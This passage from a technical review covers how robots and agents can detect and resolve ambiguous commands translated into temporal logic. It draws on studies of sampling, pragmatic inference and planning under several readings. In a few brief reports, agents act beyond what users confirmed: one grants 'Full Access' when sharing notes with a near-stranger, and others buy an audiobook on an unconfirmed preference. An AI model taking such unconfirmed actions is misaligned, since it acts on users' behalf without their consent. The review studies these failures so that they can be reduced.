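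The researchers then checked whether both formulas appeared among a model's five most probable outputs. Most models scored zero on most kinds of ambiguity, because the five outputs tended to be variants of the same reading. When the prompt included examples of both readings, however, some models matched the proportions of the two readings in the prompt very closely. These models were small by today's standards, and newer ones may do better, but the contrast suggests that a model can often express a second reading that it does not produce without such examples.

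A translator can therefore ask for the readings directly, though the answer may be incomplete. When Fushimi and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, it missed three readings. Two of them belonged to the same sentence, for which it produced no correct reading.

Models can also learn to make such lists. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to give every interpretation of a request, with an answer for each. They rewarded the models for covering all the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for adding no spurious ones when it was clear. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baselines did, both in conversational question answering and in translating requests into formal queries.

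A list of readings can be long and still lack the right one. Suppose a model varies the order of the errand's visits and the status of the café but always applies the park ban to the whole trip. It could list nine of the 18 possible specifications without including one that suits a speaker who meant the ban to cover only the café stop. More samples of the same kind would not help, because they would not vary the scope of the ban.

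Fushimi and colleagues instead get their candidate formulas from a grammatical parser, which keeps up to 40 possible ways of grouping the words in a sentence. Fixed templates then turn each grouping into a formula. "Reach B", for example, always becomes an "eventually" and "avoid A" an "always not", so any difference between the formulas comes from the grouping. The software merges formulas that have the same standard form and adds up their scores. On the twelve test sentences, it produced no readings beyond the reference ones.

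The scores themselves are less helpful:

| Command | Shares of the readings |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A | 68%, 32% |
| Reach B within 10 seconds or reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A | 86%, 14% |
| Reach B within 10 seconds and then reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A | 99%, 1% |

In the last command, the reading that keeps the robot out of A for the whole trip has only a 1% share. A set of ten samples drawn in these proportions would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The disagreement would be 0.01, although people can easily find two readings in the sentence. When a translator has the full list of readings, counting them works better than measuring their spread, particularly if the rare reading is the safer one.

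However, parsing reveals only some of the ways a command can be unclear. "The pharmacy and the bank" has the same grammatical structure whether or not the order matters, so a parser would produce only one candidate. It also wouldn't detect a missing deadline.

Grammar can also help sort samples from a language model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker that uses fixed rules to derive the possible readings of an English sentence, then tests whether a candidate formula is equivalent to any of them. It certifies the candidate, reports that no derivable reading matches, reports that the formula is malformed, or abstains. It works with first-order logic, but a similar checker for robot commands could certify the first group in the errand table and reject the third. It would also reject the second group unless its rules allowed "and" to mean "and then".

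### Does an ambiguous command produce varied formulas?

All sampling methods assume that a model faced with two readings will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that this assumption often fails for ordinary questions. Given an ambiguous question, models tended to answer the same interpretation each time, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for questions they answered incorrectly. For some models, stated confidence was a better sign of ambiguity than disagreement among answers.

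The most thorough test comes from programming. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) studies what happens when a task description allows several different programs. In one example, a function should return the maximum value of a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts all agreed in returning the largest number of any kind, but they all failed because the hidden tests required the largest whole number.

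Richter and Papadakis use "semantic collapse" to mean that all the sampled programs behave identically, and "detrimental collapse" to mean that they are also all wrong. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three standard sets of Python problems: MBPP (378 tasks), HumanEval (164) and LiveCodeBench (182). Each set also had altered versions with less clear descriptions. For MBPP, one version was ambiguous, one left out requirements, and one contained contradictions. Two programs counted as behaving identically if they gave the same outputs on all the benchmark's test inputs.

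Varied output did become more common when the descriptions were unclear. Inconsistency, the chance that a random test input tells two random programs apart, rose by a factor of 2.79 on average. But the average conceals a large number of tasks on which nothing varied. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini with ten programs per task:

| Altered tasks | All ten agreed | Agreed and wrong | Agreed and wrong with the original description |
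|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 11.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the ten programs agreed about half the time, and 46% of those agreements were wrong. The other two models showed the same pattern, with all ten programs agreeing on between 50% and 73% of the altered MBPP tasks. The ambiguity had less effect on HumanEval, probably because its descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that clarify some of the wording. Results on LiveCodeBench barely changed, since its problems are hard enough for models to agree on wrong answers even when the description is clear.

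Larger samples reduce detrimental collapse, but slowly. On the original MBPP tasks, it fell from 19.6% with five programs to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Making the model's choices more random also helped a little. It takes about 300 identical samples to be 95% confident that the model would produce anything different less than 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing that many samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391, or roughly a dollar per task. Even then, the samples would show only that the model rarely varies, and the command could still have a second reading that the model never produces.

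They also simulated a system that asks a question whenever its programs disagree. A language model that knew the intended program played the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. The system never asked about the 23% of tasks on which its programs agreed and were wrong. When it did ask, the final program was still wrong on roughly half of the tasks. One reason is that the questions concerned only the differences between the programs. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the user's answer resolves that case but doesn't correct the main misunderstanding.

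### How far does this carry over to formulas?

No comparable experiment exists for temporal logic, and generating programs is only partly similar to generating formulas. Richter and Papadakis could compare programs only on a limited set of inputs, so some that seemed identical may have differed on other inputs. An equivalence check on LTL formulas covers every possible trace, so collapse should be somewhat less common. The study also used artificially unclear descriptions and models from 2025. It counted a program as wrong if it differed from what the original task required, which may be impossible to work out from a contradictory description.

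Other differences suggest that disagreement is a weaker signal for formulas than for programs. A program has many details that can vary, whereas a formula for an errand has few, so sampled formulas have fewer places to differ. Translation models also learn from data sets that store one formula per sentence and apply fixed conventions, such as leaving lists of places unordered, which rewards them for giving the same answer every time. The existing evidence on logic fits this concern. It includes the test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues and a finding by Wang and colleagues that disagreement among samples was only a weak sign of a wrong STL formula, because consistent samples were often wrong.

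VERIMED comes closest to a test on real specifications, but its results are hard to interpret. The paper does not report a manual check of the 52 dialysis requirements that the system did not flag, so the number of ambiguous requirements it missed is unknown.

Some of the 12 that it did flag may not have been ambiguous. The paper lists six distinct encodings for each of two requirements and 14 for another, but five attempts could produce at most five if each gave a single formula. Presumably some attempts split a requirement into several statements. One of the requirements with six encodings makes the machine do two things when a fluid's conductivity goes out of range. Two separate statements would mean the same as one combined statement, but a program that compares individual statements would report a disagreement.

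Other disagreements were real. "Within 33 to 40°C" produced formulas that included both limits, neither limit, or only the upper one, and the witnesses were the temperatures 33 and 40 themselves. VERIMED gave such witnesses to the model and had it rewrite the requirement until all the samples agreed, which worked for all 12. (A witness can also serve as a question for the user, although Mendoza (2026) warns that choosing among n candidates this way may take on the order of n traces.)

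Sampled formulas can agree after a rewrite without capturing the right reading of the requirement. In one example, the original requirement was for a pump to deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume", and the new version required it to deliver the drug at exactly the set rate. The samples now agreed because the model had deleted the set-volume option, which had caused the disagreement. VERIMED shows the final text to the user, who would have to notice the omission.

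Using several models adds some variety, because their tendencies may differ. But *HyperLogic* (2026), in which two models independently translated each logic problem, warns that both can still misinterpret a problem in the same way.

### How much should a translator infer from the split?

A rough calculation shows what each outcome is worth. Suppose 20 of every 100 commands are ambiguous, about the rate in the ConfoNL robot instructions. Suppose also that samples disagree on half of the ambiguous commands, as GPT-4.1-mini's programs did, and on a fifth of the clear ones because of translation errors. The last figure is only a guess. The results would be:

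| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous commands | 10 | 10 |
| Clear commands | 16 | 64 |

The chance that a command is ambiguous rises from 20% to 38% when the samples disagree and falls to 14% when they agree. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look more closely, and the witness shows where to look, but most of the flagged commands here would need a better translation rather than a clarifying question. If the translator made fewer mistakes on clear commands, disagreement would be stronger evidence of ambiguity. Agreement would be only slightly stronger evidence that a command is clear, because the samples would still agree on half of the ambiguous commands.

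A separate sign of ambiguity would make the split easier to interpret. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty scores, since those scores mix ambiguity in the question with gaps in the model's knowledge. Its method needs training examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, but the usual data sets for temporal logic have no such labels. For now, a translator can parse the sentence for alternative groupings and go through a fixed list of common doubts, such as whether order matters and how long a ban lasts. Neither check depends on varied samples, so going through the list would raise the question of order for the errand even if all ten samples were F p ∧ F b ∧ G ¬k.

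## Can context settle the meaning without a question?

A translator that checks commands against a fixed list of possible ambiguities will find several in almost any errand, and few people would want a robot that asked about all of them. Human listeners resolve most ambiguities without asking. If someone who has just complained about having no cash asks a messenger to go to "the pharmacy and the bank", the messenger will go to the bank before trying to pay at the pharmacy. Listeners also consider what the speaker could have said instead. "The pharmacy, then the bank" takes no longer to say, so a speaker who cared about the order could easily have said so.

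### What the speaker could have said

The rational speech acts model (RSA) calculates a speaker's likely meaning from what they said and what they could have said instead. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates it with three faces: one has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker who can mention either the hat or the glasses says "my friend has glasses". Most people pick the face with only glasses, because "hat" would have singled out the face with both.

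The model has three parts, which Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, writes in essentially this form, with u for the words and m for the meaning:

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) · P(m)
- Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α[ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) · P(m)

The term ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the words fit the meaning and 0 if not. P(m) is the prior, the probability of the meaning before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means that the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful words. With α = 1 and no costs, the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the literal listener's belief in the right meaning.

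For the errand, take two possible intentions (no order, or pharmacy first) and two phrases ("and" or "then"). "And" fits both intentions, while "then" fits only the second. With even odds at the start, the model gives:

| | No order | Pharmacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "and" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief after "then" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "and" | 1 | 1/3 |
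| Chance that the speaker says "then" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "and" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A speaker who wants the pharmacy first would say "then" two times out of three, so hearing "and" is evidence against that intention. The pragmatic listener gives the unordered reading a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

Suppose that 80% of such errands require visiting the pharmacy first, and that only the pragmatic listener uses this prior. The ordered reading then scores 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27 and the unordered one 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so after normalization the ordered reading has a probability of about 0.57. It is the more probable reading whenever its prior is above 0.75.

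The result also depends on the model's other settings and on the list of alternative phrases. Degen notes that models differ on whether the literal listener also uses the prior. If it does, 0.57 becomes 0.64. If the speaker is instead more careful, with α = 2, 0.57 drops to 0.44 and the unordered reading becomes more likely. Adding "in either order" as a third phrase gives speakers with no order in mind a precise option, and with even prior odds the probabilities return to 0.5 each. Penalizing that phrase for its length, so that it is half as attractive, raises the unordered reading back to 0.6.

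*(RSA)²* (2025), which extends RSA to figurative language, proves that standard RSA, at any setting, gives zero probability to readings that the literal meaning excludes. If a translator's list of literal readings is incomplete, standard RSA will therefore not add the missing ones.

The model describes human listeners fairly well in simple games. In an experiment Goodman and Frank report, people divided $100 in bets among the objects a speaker might mean, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. But Degen cites early evidence that prior beliefs affect the interpretation of words such as "some" less than the formula predicts. Goodman and Frank also point out that real speakers choose their words under time pressure. Someone giving a command in a hurry may say "and" without considering "then".

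Machines can gain from such inference. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared a literal listener with one that inferred what the speaker valued. Across 1,203 instructions, the inference raised the expected reward by 0.42 on average, because an instruction for one situation then also guided choices in others. It slightly lowered the reward across 1,569 descriptions. The gain also depends on a correct model of the speaker. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that was wrong about how far ahead the speaker was planning could do worse than a literal one. A listener that considered several possible planning horizons made more cautious inferences and avoided this risk.

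### Adapting to a careless speaker

If a speaker says "and" no matter what they intend, the word carries no information about order, and the listener should fall back on the prior. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models learn which speakers to trust. The models played a building game in which some instructions left out the colour or number of blocks. The natural inference is to copy the previous structure. One speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when that inference was correct. The other, Lisa, gave twelve incomplete instructions, and the inference was wrong for eight of them. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn the difference.

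Each correct structure added 10 points to the score, each wrong one subtracted 10, and each question subtracted 5. The best strategy was to ask Lisa about all twelve incomplete instructions and Pia about none. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Lisa 12 questions and Pia 11.75, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked Lisa 9.5 and Pia 8.5. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude.

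Yet in a version without questions, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. It had information about Lisa's reliability that it did not use when deciding whether to ask. The people who asked questions also directed most of them to Lisa, although they received no answers. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

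### Using the speaker's actions

What a speaker does can also show what they mean. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that looks for the goal that best explains a person's words and actions together:

1. For each possible goal, a planner works out what the person and the robot would do together to reach it efficiently.
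2. CLIPS compares the person's actual movements with each plan.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a summary of part of each plan.
4. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods.

In symbols,

P(g, π | a, u) ∝ P(g) · P(π | g) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, π) · P(uₜ | sₜ, π),

where g is the goal, π the joint plan, sₜ the situation at step t, aₜ the person's action and uₜ their words, if any. The formula leaves out the robot's own actions on purpose. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still could treat its own idleness as evidence that the person did not need help.

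Suppose the person requesting the errand hands the robot a receipt for a pharmacy refund and a paying-in slip for the bank. Assume that 90% of people who need the pharmacy first would do this, compared with 10% of people who don't mind the order. After the word "and", the probabilities were 0.75 for no required order and 0.25 for pharmacy first. The new scores are 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for no required order and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for pharmacy first. Dividing by their sum raises the probability of pharmacy first from 0.25 to 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75.

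Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with coloured keys, doors and gems, and on 25 household tasks. In one household task, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives". The instruction gives no number, but the plates imply three of each. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the person's true goal:

| Method | Puzzles | Household tasks |
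|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |

No method could reach 1, because some puzzles did not contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS was also better at choosing how to help. Its precision in the puzzles was 0.97, compared with 0.65 for an assistant that followed the instruction literally and as efficiently as possible.

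The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about current models. It was also uneven, because CLIPS was given an exact description of each puzzle while GPT-4V was given a picture. CLIPS also had a short list of possible goals, which it checked one by one. This method could handle the errand's eighteen possible specifications but not a missing deadline. CLIPS also cannot yet ask a question when the evidence leaves the goal unclear.

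*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) takes a similar approach to requests such as "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Its system first infers what the person is trying to do, in this case tidy a room, and then decides what "that" refers to.

### Ruling out what the robot cannot do

The robot's surroundings can eliminate some interpretations. *PRISM* (2026), a test of household agents, restricts each action to objects that are in an accessible room, visible and suitable for the action, so an agent can open a door but not a plate. *LBAP* (2024) is less strict and scores how plausible each candidate action is in the scene, then combines that score with the language model's confidence. Translators also need context, because the same words can require different formulas in different domains. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) therefore supplies a description of each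 proposition along with the sentence.

When the candidates are whole formulas, a planner can search the map for a path that satisfies each one, and the translator can drop any formula that has no such path.

However, the speaker may have meant something impossible. In the earlier example, where the only road to the bank crosses the park, a filter would drop the reading that bans the park for the whole trip and keep the one that bans it only on the way to the café. The robot would then drive through the park to the bank. That is right if the speaker knows about the road, but a speaker who has forgotten about it may well have meant the ban to cover the whole trip.

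The filter should therefore depend on what the speaker knows. Suppose the whole-trip reading has a prior of 0.9 and the café-only reading 0.1, and let κ be the probability that the speaker knows the road crosses the park. A speaker who knows this would not ask for the impossible, so the weight of the whole-trip reading falls to 0.9(1 − κ), while the café-only reading stays at 0.1. If κ is below about 0.89, the whole-trip reading is still more likely, and the robot should report a conflict rather than reinterpret the command.

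A feasible, convenient option can also be wrong. In a case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked GPT-4.1 to share some notes with a person they barely knew and did not specify an access level. The model left the setting at its default, "Full Access".

### Learning from past requests

A user's history can supply details that the map cannot, such as which of three pharmacies they normally use. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, tested how well current models use such a history. They gave seven models a record of 3,051 past activities by a fictional phone user, along with 130 incomplete requests. A request to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow" leaves out the restaurant, which the record reveals, and also the time and the number of guests, which only the user can supply. The models could put questions to a simulated user. Here are the results for four of them:

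| Model | Required actions completed | Details in the history correct | Details only the user knew correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |

The models could usually operate the apps but often made the wrong choices for the user. Claude Opus 5 asked for only about 44% of the details it could not learn any other way, and the other models asked for fewer. Some errors were deliberate guesses, while others occurred because the model did not treat the detail as a choice, as when it booked a return trip using the dates the app had filled in. Ning and colleagues chose answers that differed from the apps' defaults where they could, so guessing probably failed more often than it would in ordinary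 use.

More history helped only with the details it contained. Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant events raised its score on those details from 35% to 63%, and giving it the full record did not raise the score again. But with the full record, the model asked for only 21.2% of the details that only the user knew, down from 33.6% with no history. A long record seems to make a request look more complete than it is.

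Habits are also a poor guide when the user wants something different from usual. The models' choices were less accurate when an instruction contradicted the user's usual behaviour (only 11 tasks) or when a preference had recently changed (only 10). *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how an agent that had stored a confident note about a preference no longer detected any ambiguity and stopped asking, so it missed later changes to that preference. Corrections fixed this, but only after the agent had made a mistake.

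Stored notes can mislead even when the user's preferences have not changed. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that agents sometimes applied one person's preference to other people, or were still influenced by an outdated preference after recognising its replacement. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), all four agents tested bought an audiobook based on a supposed preference without confirming it. In another case, a user accepted a suggestion about calls with one person, and agents also applied it to a call with the user's editor.

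If a speaker once told a delivery robot to avoid the park because of mud, and the robot saved this as "avoids the park", it could add G ¬k (never enter the park) to the specification for every later errand. A better note would record who set the rule, whether the speaker agreed to it, and which trips it covers. The current command should override the note when they conflict.

### Stating the assumption

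Even a well-supported inference is hard for the user to check, because the robot's behaviour may not reveal it until something goes wrong. The robot can state its assumption before it leaves: "I'll go to the bank first, then the pharmacy, and stay out of the park the whole way." The user can object if the assumption is wrong, but otherwise doesn't have to answer.

The evidence for this is mixed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details from questions for three AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The agents usually showed no sign of recognising the omission. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, the omission reduced report quality more when the agent recognised it than when it did not. Stating an assumption may not have caused the larger drop, since the agents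 may have recognised only the more serious omissions. The main reason to state an assumption is to let someone correct it before the agent acts on it, and nobody could do that in this study.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied whether people make good use of such statements. Twelve people checked a web-browsing agent's answers, sometimes with an ordinary log of its actions and sometimes with a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When they caught an error, they did so moderately faster with the new interface. But their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they were considerably more confident in it with the new interface. A list of sensible-looking assumptions can apparently reassure people without helping them find the wrong one. The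 study was small and, again, people saw the assumptions only after the work was done.

In another twelve-person study, reported in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), participants found that an agent disrupted their work when it sent a message before every physical action. An agent that never communicated was harder for them to understand and trust.

A robot should therefore mention only the assumptions that affect its plan, and do so while the speaker can still object. It can find these assumptions by checking its planned trace against each plausible reading of the command. If it plans to visit the bank first, the plan violates the pharmacy-first reading, so it should mention the order. If it already plans to visit the pharmacy first, it doesn't need to mention the order.

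## Can a robot act well while several readings remain open?

A trip to the pharmacy and then the bank suits both a speaker who wants that order and one who has no preference, so a robot that takes this route doesn't need to find out which the speaker meant. Planners can search for such routes if they receive several weighted formulas instead of one.

Suppose a translator gives the first three ordering formulas weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the two shops are five minutes apart:

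| Formula | Weight | {p}, {b} (12 minutes) | {b}, {p} (9 minutes) | {b}, {p}, {b} (14 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered: F p ∧ F b | 0.6 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Sequenced: F(p ∧ F b) | 0.3 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Ordered: (¬b U p) ∧ F b | 0.1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Total weight satisfied | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Going to the pharmacy first takes three minutes longer than the fastest route but satisfies every formula on the list. The robot doesn't need to ask about the order of the stops, since an answer could save at most three minutes.

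An ordinary planner can find this route by searching for a path that satisfies all the candidates together, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ. Here the conjunction is equivalent to the ordered formula, because that formula implies the other two. The weights matter only when no such path exists or when the path is too long.

### From a belief to a reward

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, worked out how a robot could use the weights. They represent the task as a belief, which assigns a probability P(φ) to each formula in a finite list. They derived their beliefs from demonstrations. A robot that has only seen people lay the dishes before the cutlery can't tell whether that order is a rule or a coincidence, so it keeps both possibilities. A translator could instead base the probabilities on how often each formula appears among its samples, or on the scores that Fushimi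 and colleagues give to their readings.

Let s(φ) be 1 if a finished trace satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. PUnS offers four rewards, shown here with their values for the two shorter trips:

| Criterion | Reward | Pharmacy first | Bank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | s(φ*), where φ* has the highest probability | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ) | 3 | −1 |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(φ) | 1 | 0.2 |
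| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over the likeliest formulas, adding them until their total reaches 1 − δ | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The "most likely" criterion rates both trips equally, so the planner would take the faster one and fail the speaker 40% of the time. "Maximum coverage" counts formulas regardless of their weights, so a reading that the translator splits into three slight variants counts three times. Shah, Li and Shah recommend this criterion when each formula comes from a different expert and the aim is to satisfy as many experts as possible.

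The "minimum regret" criterion in PUnS maximises the total probability of the satisfied formulas. If S is that total, the reward is S − (1 − S) = 2S − 1, so going to the bank first, with S = 0.6, earns a reward of 0.2. The chance-constrained version drops the least likely formulas and then applies the same criterion, which saves computation.

None of the four rewards includes travel time. Apart from the mild preference for short runs that learning algorithms usually build in, a PUnS robot would drive for an extra hour to satisfy a formula with a weight of 0.01. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, acknowledge that trying to satisfy many formulas can over-constrain a task. A simple correction is to minimise

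T + B(1 − S),

where T is the travel time and B the cost of a failed errand, in minutes. Visiting the pharmacy first is then worthwhile if 3 < 0.4B, so a failure has to cost more than seven and a half minutes.

A reinforcement learner must also track its progress on each formula. After each moment, PUnS rewrites every formula into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. If the first moment is {p}, all three ordering formulas become F b. If it is {b}, the unordered formula becomes F p, the sequenced one stays the same, and the ordered one becomes false. The list of rewritten formulas is the state of a combined automaton. Separate automata for the three formulas have four, three and four states, which would allow 48 combinations, but only six can occur. As with a single formula, the learner receives this state along with its position on the map. It receives the reward once every formula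 has become true or false.

### What the experiments found

Shah, Li and Shah trained a robot arm to set a table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order because they were stacked. After 30 demonstrations, the belief contained 25 formulas, and the correct one was only the fourth most likely. The researchers ran each trained policy 20 times on the arm and 20,000 times in simulation:

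| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Successes on the arm | Violations in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules, and a robot that relied on it broke that rule about half the time. Adding the next two formulas almost eliminated the violations, even though none of the three was correct. Presumably the three together contained the rules that mattered.

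The last column shows that this caution narrows the robot's choice of orders. The task allows 6,720 valid orders, and the policy that tried to satisfy all 25 formulas used fewer than a third of them. That hardly matters when setting a table, but on an errand, one of the unused orders may be the quickest.

The experiment is good evidence that planning for several formulas can work better than planning for the most likely one. It is weaker evidence about commands, because the demonstrations came from people doing the task correctly, and formulas learned from them are likely to share most of their constraints. Two readings of a sentence may have much less in common.

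### When no trip satisfies every reading

Two speakers could give the same command with opposite orders in mind. One doesn't want the robot carrying cash into the pharmacy, so it must not visit the bank first. The other wants medicine that has to stay cold, so it must not visit the pharmacy first:

(¬b U p) ∧ F b

(¬p U b) ∧ F p

A trace satisfies both formulas only if it reaches both places at the same moment, which is impossible if the shops are in separate buildings.

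The looser sequenced formulas, F(p ∧ F b) and F(b ∧ F p), would not conflict, because the trace {b}, {p}, {b} satisfies both. A robot should therefore check whether a repeat visit would reconcile two readings before treating them as incompatible. Here a repeat visit doesn't help, because it can't undo the harm from the early stop.

Suppose the cash reading has a probability of 0.7 and the medicine reading 0.3. Carrying the cash costs 20 in some common unit, and spoiling the medicine costs 60. Ignoring travel time, the two plans compare as follows:

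| Plan | Probability satisfied | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy first | 0.7 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 60 |
| Bank first | 0.3 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 20 |

The robot would visit the pharmacy first under the "most likely" and "minimum regret" criteria, and the two orders tie under "maximum coverage". But visiting the bank first has the lower average loss. Probabilities alone are not enough to choose between conflicting readings, because some mistakes are worse than others.

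An example from Shah, Li and Shah shows how much the criteria can differ. Two compatible formulas had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, incompatible with both, had 0.8. "Maximum coverage" satisfied the first two, while "minimum regret" satisfied only the third.

Decision theorists use "regret" differently from PUnS. As Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it, the regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true objective. Applied to formulas, minimax regret chooses the policy π that achieves

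min over π of max over φ of [V*(φ) − V(φ, π)],

where V(φ, π) is the value of π if φ is correct, and V*(φ) is the best value possible for φ. The result comes with a guarantee: whichever formula is correct, no other policy would have done better by more than this amount.

In the table, minimax regret favours visiting the bank first, because the largest possible loss is then 20 instead of 60. It would do so even if the medicine reading had a probability of only 0.01, although visiting the bank first would then lose 19.8 on average and visiting the pharmacy first only 0.6. Minimax regret suits a robot with no trustworthy weights, if someone has removed far-fetched readings and translation errors from the list. With reasonable weights and loss estimates, minimising the average loss makes more sense, perhaps with a limit on the largest loss.

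Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, even for a finite list of possible models. The models can differ in rewards alone, so candidate formulas fit the problem once the automaton's state is part of the model. Their exact algorithm proved its answer optimal within five minutes on 9 of 13 test problems, each with 5 to 20 models.

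They also studied a planner that prepares several policies and picks one when the true model becomes known, just before the start. Going from one policy to two brought the largest drop in worst-case regret on all six kinds of problem and removed the regret entirely on two of them. None of the problems involved commands or temporal logic, but the result suggests that a robot with many candidate formulas may need only two or three prepared plans.

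### Leaving the choice until later

Conflicting readings of a command often require the same first steps. If a command could refer to either the bank or the pharmacy, and the same road leads toward both before it forks, the robot can drive to the fork before deciding between them.

Planners can make this precise with a winning region, the set of situations from which the robot can still guarantee a formula. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2023) uses one to combine a duty, which the robot must fulfil, with a right, which it may decide to fulfil later. In the paper's example, a robot must clean a room on a circular hallway and may want to recharge. Either direction leads to the room, but only the one past the charging station leaves enough battery to recharge afterwards.

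The algorithm first finds the winning region for the duty and the right together, then finds a strategy that fulfils the duty without leaving that region. Its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential, the same class as for the duty alone. The same computation also provides a strategy for fulfilling both, so the robot can switch to it at any time. In the errand, the pharmacy and the bank would be the duty and the café the right. The robot would choose a route that lets it still reach the café before closing time, and the speaker could decide about coffee on the way.

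This method requires that the duty and the right can be achieved together, so it does not apply to the cash and medicine readings. For those, the robot could stay where it can still guarantee either reading on its own, and choose between them at the last point where both remain possible.

An action that the robot can physically reverse may still permanently fix a formula's truth value. Driving out of the park does not restore G ¬k, because the trace still contains a moment in the park. Skipping the café, by contrast, leaves F c satisfiable as long as the robot still has time to go there. When it is unclear whether a ban applies, the robot should therefore obey it first and relax it later if the speaker permits. If the park ban might cover the whole trip or only the café stop, staying out of the park keeps both readings open.

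Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested a robot that starts helping before it knows the goal. A person used a joystick to steer a robot arm with a fork towards one of several bites of food. The usual method waits until it is confident which bite the person wants. In this task it helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. The new method chose the action a that minimises

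Σ p(g) Q(a, g),

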